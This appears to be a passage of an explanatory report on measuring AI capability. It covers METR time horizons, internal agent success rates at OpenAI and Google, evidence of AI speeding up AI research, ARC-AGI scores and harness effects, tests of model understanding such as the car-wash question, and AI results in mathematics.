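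A different error, in how METR relates task length to difficulty, would affect the trend. METR's formula treats each doubling of the time a human needs as the same increase in difficulty for the AI. The statistician William Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. He found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

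This complicates the claim of steady exponential growth, but it doesn't support the sceptics. The rise from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1 took 21 months and fell mostly within the easy stretch. The next rise, ninefold to about 6 hours for GPT-5.2, took only a year, even though it was harder by Fithian's account.

METR has also tried other reasonable ways to fit the curve. Most of them lower the recent 50% horizons and many raise the 80% ones, although the results generally stay within the published error bars (METR, 2026).

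All these figures describe programming and closely related work. METR found horizons of similar length in mathematics, but METR (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### What agents finish inside OpenAI and Google

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. OpenAI has data on tasks closer to ordinary work, because its researchers give work to coding agents all day. It published figures in September 2026 and added to them in November.

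OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' unaided success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

Success depends on the kind of task at least as much as on its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives figures for broader categories, including 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

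More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data needed at least one human intervention, according to irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon hasn't done the job alone, though it may still save its user hours.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart, for a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the author and investor Ramez Naam used both companies' charts to work out the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI.

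### A gap of 33 to 41 times

Naam argues that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times too long for OpenAI's real work and 41 times too long for Google's. He also thinks the gap is growing. His figures imply benchmark-based 80% horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google.

Naam derived those horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rather than from direct measurements by METR. The conversion uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point increase in the index. An error of five points would therefore halve or double the gap, but even half the gap would be a large discrepancy to explain.

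Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors who are new to the code, and they need much longer than people who know it. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, by tuesdaybornwhale, describes an experiment in which METR compared the two groups on real issues in one of its own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the usual maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates reflect the speed of its own researchers, this difference alone would reduce the factor of 33 to between 1.8 and 6.6. Naam allows for a factor of up to 10 here, which would leave a gap of 3 or 4. The experiment was too small for any of these numbers to serve as a conversion rate.

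Unclear instructions widen the gap further. METR writes its tasks to include all the necessary information, but a busy researcher may ask for something vague or impossible. If a tenth of requests would fail whatever the agent did, it would have to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With β at 0.58, that higher success rate shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.3. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would reach only 80%. Naam corrected OpenAI's figure for ambiguous and unsolvable requests and for faulty tools, and says the correction does not change his conclusions much.

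The companies' figures also depend on which tasks people delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in the mix of tasks. If half of the requests were for monitoring training runs and half for inference code, agents would succeed at 52% overall. If researchers then shifted to 70% monitoring, the rate would rise to 63% with no change in the agents. The success rate can also understate improvement, because people give harder work to an agent they trust more.

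Naam's claim that the gap is growing depends on the 80% threshold. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two ranges, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, which isn't much slower than on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon from the same fit rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and the 80% values lie far outside the ranges OpenAI reported, so the match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck.

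The contrast makes sense because agents now finish many more long tasks than in March but still fail at some short ones, for reasons that have little to do with length. Naam's 80% figures therefore matter to an employer who wants to stop checking an agent's work. The 50% horizon is more relevant to one who expects to check everything anyway, and it seems to be rising quickly in real work too.

### Tasks that no program can score

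METR had conceded much of Naam's case before he made it. On its page about time horizons, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer. It also says that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, quotes METR's list of ways its tasks differ from real work. For example, the tasks involve no other people or agents, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

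The November update partly fills the gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence on the abilities that matter for AI research. The update includes more open-ended tasks, and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its own research, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

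The newest models are nonetheless improving at this work. METR rated the test designs of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated the best designs "clearly below the bar". METR has too few such tasks to fit a trend, and Matt Putz, a researcher on the update, expects that fitting one will remain difficult.

A plausible reason for the difference is that models have improved fastest where a program can check their answers during training, as in mathematics and programming. A program can't check the choice of a research direction in this way, and it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

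Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few people will spend a week or more on a task so that METR can time them. The "working week" figure for GPT-6 Astra is therefore less certain than the 40 minutes for o1, though both appear on the same kind of chart.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI can do AI research, each generation of models could help build the next one faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led.

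Even if the 26% of the work took no time, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would have to come mostly from helping people with the work they still lead.

METR's review of Anthropic suggests that this is happening. For several months METR's researchers examined the company's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Their conclusions are quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The researchers estimate that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Six weeks earlier, the system card for Opus 5.5, the model's safety and capability report, had put the speed-up at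 1.5 times or more.

The best public evidence for the doubling is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, mainly by assisting staff rather than working alone. METR is less sure about late 2025, when other causes probably played a large part.

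One of those causes may be money. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, though their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

These findings are compatible, because a company also spends money on staff, data, experiments and agents. At OpenAI, the median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day in October at the prices outside customers pay, 62% more than in September. An economist can count that cost as an input, and METR can count the agents' work as AI doing research. To separate the two, someone would have to estimate how fast the company would have advanced if it had spent the same money on people and experiments.

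Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals for part of this period, which Naam thinks accounts for much of its faster progress. Figures from OpenAI fit that explanation. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the leading models since late 2024, although OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily. The two indices aren't identical, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

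OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the ideas behind its models. Infobae reports that they credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra's initial training, and said models helped carry the ideas out. For the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents seldom did high-level planning in the months up to August.

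METR has tried a test that outsiders can follow more easily. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and since 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed takes people about 16 hours of work, or $2,500. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run, starting from a version already heavily optimised by people. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

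METR defines an AI's expenditure horizon as the budget at which it and people get equal results. The highest was $3,300, and that AI did better than people on smaller budgets but worse on larger ones. This is a modest result on a hard problem, but the two models that made progress, both older than GPT-6 Astra, were newer than the two that made none.

Outsiders can't check METR's stronger finding about Anthropic in the same way. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Even the growth in index scores depends partly on unreleased models. thezvi concedes that, based on the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that Anthropic's pace has otherwise stayed the same.

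## Puzzle tests and the question of understanding

AI companies train their models extensively on programming, so a high score on a programming test may reflect a lot of practice. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed a set of puzzles to test how quickly a system learns something it hasn't practised. On each of the two newest versions, the best scores rose from almost nothing to over 90% in little more than a year. But in another test in early 2026, most of the models advised people to walk to a car wash, even though the car would then be left at home.

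### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Suppose two programs play a card game equally well, but one needed 50 practice games and the other 5 million. If both started with the same built-in knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this definition, although a test of skill would rate them equal.

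In simplified form, the definition is:

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Generalising is hard when a task differs a lot from anything the system has practised. Chollet's formula measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs, and there is no general way to calculate those lengths. His puzzles are therefore a practical substitute.

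*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people call intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet named his puzzles the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. As Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains, each puzzle uses grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Two to six pairs of grids demonstrate a rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid and get every cell correct. For example, the first grid in each pair might contain several coloured shapes on a black background, and the second only the largest. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

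The second version, released in 2025, kept this format. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about general intelligence, describes the new version as a response to systems that had beaten the first with large amounts of computing power. A high score achieved that way is little evidence of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, found systems with similar accuracy that differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

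Version 3, from March 2026, replaced the grids with simple games, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the first major format change since 2019. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a system beats the test when it learns new games using no more actions than people do. To set the human standard, the test's makers had about 500 members of the public play and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This standard is demanding because it leaves out everyone who gave up.

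### How the scores rose

The best reported score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. In between, the winner of the 2025 contest reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. The contest strictly limits computing power, so its results aren't directly comparable with those of commercial models.

The best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember.

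ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. OpenAI had argued for these features in July 2026 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. Under the official harness of the time, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every move, and the oldest moves disappeared once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

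| Reasoning effort | Astra, Standard harness | Astra, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures also come from different reasoning settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 36 points. Astra did better with the adapter and reasoning set to "none" than without the adapter at maximum effort.

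TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that a widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, uses scores from the two different harnesses. With the Standard harness alone, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with it. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. OpenAI prefers the settings its customers use, and its announcement of Astra highlighted the 99.9%, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

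Both choices are defensible. People don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the adapter makes the comparison with human players fairer. A buyer comparing two companies' models would learn more from scores on a common harness, unless both models have adapters that suit them equally well.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. It calls the result a step change but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

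The often-repeated statement that humans solve 100% of the games means only that people can solve each game. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public ones.

In the latest claim, Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level and scored 99.95% with the company's harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. ARC Prize has not verified this, and it isn't clear which games the company used. A developer can keep adjusting a harness to public games, so a test on unpublished ones would be more convincing. ARC Prize does not appear to have published a score for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model.

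### General ability or practice at puzzles

A high ARC score doesn't require general ability. Cognizant trained a model with only 75 million weights on ARC data alone. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on a single graphics processor. The model can't write an email or add up a bill, but it solved about 76% of the public puzzles in version 1. It solved only 17% in version 2, which has harder puzzles in the same format.

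A program doesn't need a neural network to solve some ARC puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe one that searches for short rules to explain the example grids. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in version 2, using about 30 seconds of ordinary computing time for each. The developers reported both results themselves, but the results support the objection in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that ARC may measure skill at one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

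Frontier models, by contrast, can do much more than solve puzzles, so they are less likely to be mere puzzle programs. But that doesn't show why their ARC scores rose. Developers knew the format and had good reason to train for it. If they generated thousands of similar games for Astra to practice on, that practice could be why it learns each new game in few actions. Chollet's formula would count the practice as experience, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions in the game itself. OpenAI has not published Astra's training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of this practice it had.

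The most informative test would try a finished model on a format its developers had never heard of. The launch of version 3 came close, and the models of March 2026 did very badly. But some of that failure probably came from the harness, since changing two settings nearly tripled a later model's score. Re-running the March models with their reasoning preserved would help show how much of the failure came from a lack of memory and how much from a lack of ability.

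Researchers could also keep a game's rules and change its appearance, for example by describing the board in words. A system that had learned the underlying skill should score about as well as before, while one that had practised on coloured grids might score much lower. Developers could test this more directly by training two versions of a model, one with ARC-like games and one without. If the version without them did nearly as well, practice at the format would not explain the score. OpenAI offers some evidence from other games. Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ends, but the game is a sequel and the model could have read a great deal about the original.

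Some of Astra's behaviour does look like learning. In one game it invented a shorthand for the parts it could move, and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". When ARC Prize let it run code in the maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for the patrols. These examples show that Astra can build a working model of an unfamiliar game, but not how much practice went into that ability or whether practice at such games helps with other tasks.

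### A definition of understanding that can be tested

People who hear that a model worked out the rules of a game often ask whether it really understood them. Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they need a testable definition. A workable definition is that a person or program understands a concept to the extent that they use it correctly when the wording changes, in new settings and in related tasks. This definition leaves aside whether a program is conscious.

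Someone who understands what a haiku is can define it, write one and recognise a faulty one, but teachers don't usually check all three. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few questions are enough to test a person's understanding. A person who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku. Because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, an examiner can choose questions that only someone with the right idea could answer correctly.

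However, if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do, they can answer those questions correctly without understanding the concepts. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the façades of the Potemkin villages. In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

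The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For those concepts, the researchers then tested whether the models could recognise examples, produce their own under set conditions, and edit a passage so that it did or didn't fit the concept. Economics doctoral students wrote the game-theory examples, and behavioural scientists labelled Reddit posts for psychological biases.

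After defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. For recognition, the paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, so the models gave the wrong answer about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also had models produce an example and then, in a separate conversation, judge whether it was correct. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which is trained to reason before answering, did so only 1.5% of the time. But reasoning didn't remove the main problem. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was almost as consistent as o3-mini but still failed 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the editing tasks.

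The study's main weakness is that it doesn't report how people did on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Some other errors look like ones people would make. In one, Claude correctly said that two people were third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, then marked its own answer wrong. Many people who can define a second cousin would also get confused by that example.

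The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it on the frontier models of late 2026. The results are good evidence that a correct definition was a poor guide to what those models could do, but not that the same is true of current models.

### Apple's puzzles and the objections to them

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 10 discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767.

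According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), ordinary models often did better than reasoning models on the simplest puzzles. The reasoning models also produced much less text when the puzzles became too hard for them. The Apple researchers took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

Critics replied that the study had confused reasoning with writing out a long answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that several models from the same period, when asked for a short program to solve the 15-disc puzzle, did so with very high accuracy. The comment describes this test as preliminary.

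Rare mistakes also add up over a long solution, as in the earlier example of ten-step problems. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the 8-disc puzzle 77% of the time, the 10-disc puzzle 36% of the time, and the 12-disc puzzle 2% of the time, even though it used the same method for all three.

Another objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of characters have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. The larger versions in Apple's test had no solution, so failing to solve them was not a mistake.

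In a later version of their paper, Apple's researchers reply that models had already failed on smaller River Crossing puzzles. They also gave models the exact procedure for Checker Jumping, a puzzle that needs fewer moves than the Tower of Hanoi, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as they did without it. This result answers the complaint about long solutions well. It also weakens the evidence from the short programs, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming textbook exercise, and a model could reproduce the program from memory without being able to follow a less familiar procedure.

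The unsolvable puzzles should not have counted against the models, but the Checker Jumping result still needs an explanation. It shows that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures, but not that they couldn't reason, since a person who understands long division may also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand steps. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer models are better at following a plan under fixed rules. But those are different puzzles, and only re-running Apple's puzzles would show how much of the weakness remains.

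### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the nearest car wash is 50 metres from home, should you walk or drive? The original post showed four chat assistants, all recommending walking.

Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, put the question to 53 models. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that 42 said "walk" the first time. When he asked each model ten times, only five were right every time, and 33 were never right. One model that initially said "drive" argued that walking burns calories and that producing food causes pollution. It gave the same argument in the ten later runs but concluded each time that the user should walk.

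Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question online, and 71.5% said "drive". Some of the others may have clicked without thinking, but careless answers from models were counted as wrong too. Seven of the 53 models scored above the human average.

Even a correct answer is weak evidence of understanding. A model might choose driving because it has inferred that the car has to be there, or because it tends to choose driving whatever the question. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these possibilities by asking each question in two versions. One has a hidden condition that rules out the tempting answer, and the other removes that condition with a small edit, such as changing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, to a lamp. A model that always chose the car would get every question right in the first version and wrong in the second.

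They tested ten models on 100 such pairs, which human raters had checked before any model saw them. The table gives the share of trials in which some of the models acted as though the condition applied. The last column, the first share minus the second, would be 100 for perfect answers and 0 for a model that ignored the condition. (The differences are calculated before rounding.)

| | Condition applies | Condition removed | Difference |
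|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the ten models on the trick questions alone, but fourth when both versions were counted. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than the human raters, even though the researchers had kept only the questions on which those raters mostly agreed. Models still had trouble with questions like the original, in which something had to be present at the destination. GPT-5.4 chose correctly on these only 47% of the time.

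Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. Someone who understands the situation would say "drive" at any distance, but six of the models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for a car had some influence on these models' answers, but only as one consideration balanced against distance.

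Newer models still fail on harder questions of this kind. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that can't be carried out, such as requests to carry water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded them with numbers that encourage calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. The researchers selected and rewrote questions to make a model fail, so these results don't measure error rates in everyday use.

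Many of these failures weren't due to missing knowledge. Another model, GLM-5.1, recognised the problem but complied with the request anyway in 44% of cases. When Wu and colleagues examined such failures and asked about the relevant fact on its own, the models usually answered correctly. The wording of the instructions also matters a lot. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car-wash question correctly in all 100 trials with a short prompt about how to reason. When that prompt was part of a longer set of instructions, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one set and 6 of 20 with another.

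By the definition above, these models only partly understand the situation, because they can state the relevant fact but don't use it reliably. Neither Li's study nor Wu's includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may do better. A correct answer to the original question would now prove little, because so many people have discussed the question online.

### Whether the sceptics keep changing the test

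Some researchers conclude from results like these that we can't infer the same things about a machine that passes a human test as we would about a person who passes it. A driving examiner sees a learner on only a few roads, but can safely assume that a person who drives well there will also recognise a fallen tree. A program that drives just as well on those roads might not recognise one. The argument applies even to machines that are better than people at most things, since they could still fail in places where no examiner would think to look. This is a problem of construct validity, because a test that measures an ability well in people may not do so in machines.

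The opposing complaint is that sceptics name a task that supposedly requires intelligence, then decide that it doesn't once a machine can do it. ARC seems to fit the pattern, since a new version follows each success, and ARC Prize is already considering tests of open-ended innovation. People who make this complaint can also point out that critics seldom hold humans to the same standard. More than a quarter of the people in Opper's survey also chose to walk to the car wash, so if that answer shows that a model doesn't understand cars, it shows the same about those people.

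Sceptics can reply that a machine's success sometimes reveals a fault in the test. Cognizant's small model scored 76% on version 1 of ARC but can do nothing else, which is a good reason to stop treating that test as evidence of general intelligence. Sceptics have a weaker case if they cannot explain what was wrong with the old test or never say what would change their minds.

The argument about human tests is strongest against people who infer broad understanding from an exam score. It doesn't show that machines lack understanding, because researchers can design tests around the mistakes machines make. Li and colleagues designed such a test, and one model matched the human raters. Anyone who accepted the test beforehand should count that result as evidence of understanding in those 100 situations, but not in all others.

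ARC Prize said when it launched version 3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its position after Astra's success. It aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. By that standard, a system would qualify as AGI only when nobody could devise another test that is easy for people and hard for the system. The criterion is consistent, but no score on a single version of ARC could meet it.

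## Mathematics, from exam problems to open questions

Mathematics is easier for outsiders to judge than most subjects, because a proof can be checked without trusting its author. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Checking a proof takes far more effort, but it too depends only on whether each step follows from earlier ones.

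AI systems have moved quickly from exam problems to questions that no mathematician could answer. By 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One company later announced a breakthrough, but its system had only found existing results in the literature. In November 2026, computers confirmed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician had found with Claude's help.

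### FrontierMath and its faulty problems

Epoch AI created FrontierMath in 2024 because few exam questions were still hard for models. Mathematicians wrote new problems whose answers are difficult to guess but easy for a program to mark. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

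The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a correction for errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. Wrong answers in the old key may have lowered the 2025 score, but this explains little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, solving the same number of the remaining 29 would have given a score of about 9%. Each problem is now worth 2.3 percentage points, so Astra missed about one, and Tier 4 is saturated.

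The errors also show a weakness of secret tests. Epoch AI keeps most of the problems private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't check the answers. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has access to many of the problems and solutions, under an agreement not to train on them.

FrontierMath grades only the final answer. A model can sometimes find it by computing small cases and guessing the pattern, without proving anything. An open problem is a harder test, because there is no answer key and the model has to give an argument that convinces people.

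### The Erdős problems that people had already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, some with cash prizes. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had solved 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others.

Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. He had listed problems as open only in the sense that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers containing the answers. Weil deleted his post. Bloom could judge the claim without knowing how GPT-5 worked, because anyone could read the papers.

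Finding those papers was useful because an old result may use different terms from the question it answers. Mathematicians miss such results too. *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a post on a mathematics blog, describes how its author and Dustin Mixon settled problem 707, even though Marshall Hall had published a counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.

Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. For nearly 80 years, mathematicians believed that the best arrangements looked roughly like square grids. An OpenAI model disproved this in a new result that the company announced in May 2026. Even Marcus (2026), in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, called the result "clearly impressive".

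Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, from September 2026, shows better how often models fail because its problems were chosen in advance. AI systems solved 2 of its 68 open problems (3%) within a fixed budget, and 5 (7%) counting all attempts. Those rates would be low on an exam but are remarkable for problems that specialists had left unsolved.

### What a proof in Lean guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which users write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. The software translates these into the basic axioms of mathematics and checks that everything follows, as Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explains in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022). If a step doesn't follow, Lean rejects the proof.

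Checking a proof with software such as Lean helps when an argument is too complicated for its own author to be sure of. Peter Scholze has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he asked Buzzard about using Lean because he feared he had missed something in one of his proofs. Such checking helps even more with AI systems, which can produce thousands of plausible but faulty arguments. It also lets a company keep its model secret while everyone can still check the proof.

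Translating a proof into Lean used to be very slow. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project on the prime number theorem in which volunteers worked through small pieces at weekends. In September 2026 Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. By November the company said it could do the job in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Meta claimed in May to have translated 26 textbooks, but the results were full of errors.

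Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that the statement is the one the author meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. If the author writes "at most 2" in the file, a prime paired with itself qualifies. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is then enough, and Lean accepts it even though the conjecture remains unproven.

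The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis". To guard against this, Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, includes several famous conjectures whose statements its maintainers have checked. Somebody still has to read the definitions, but they are usually far shorter than the proof.

People must also decide whether a theorem matters, because Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, whether it shows that 8,052 is even or solves a famous problem.

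### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how thick it is) and f any outside force, such as a pump. The second term on the left describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate the motion. Viscosity spreads the motion out. The problem is whether the motion can ever become so concentrated, despite viscosity, that the velocity becomes infinite in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

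A simpler equation shows how this can happen. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, its value at time t is 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at t = 0.5 and 10 at t = 0.9, and it has no finite value at t = 1.

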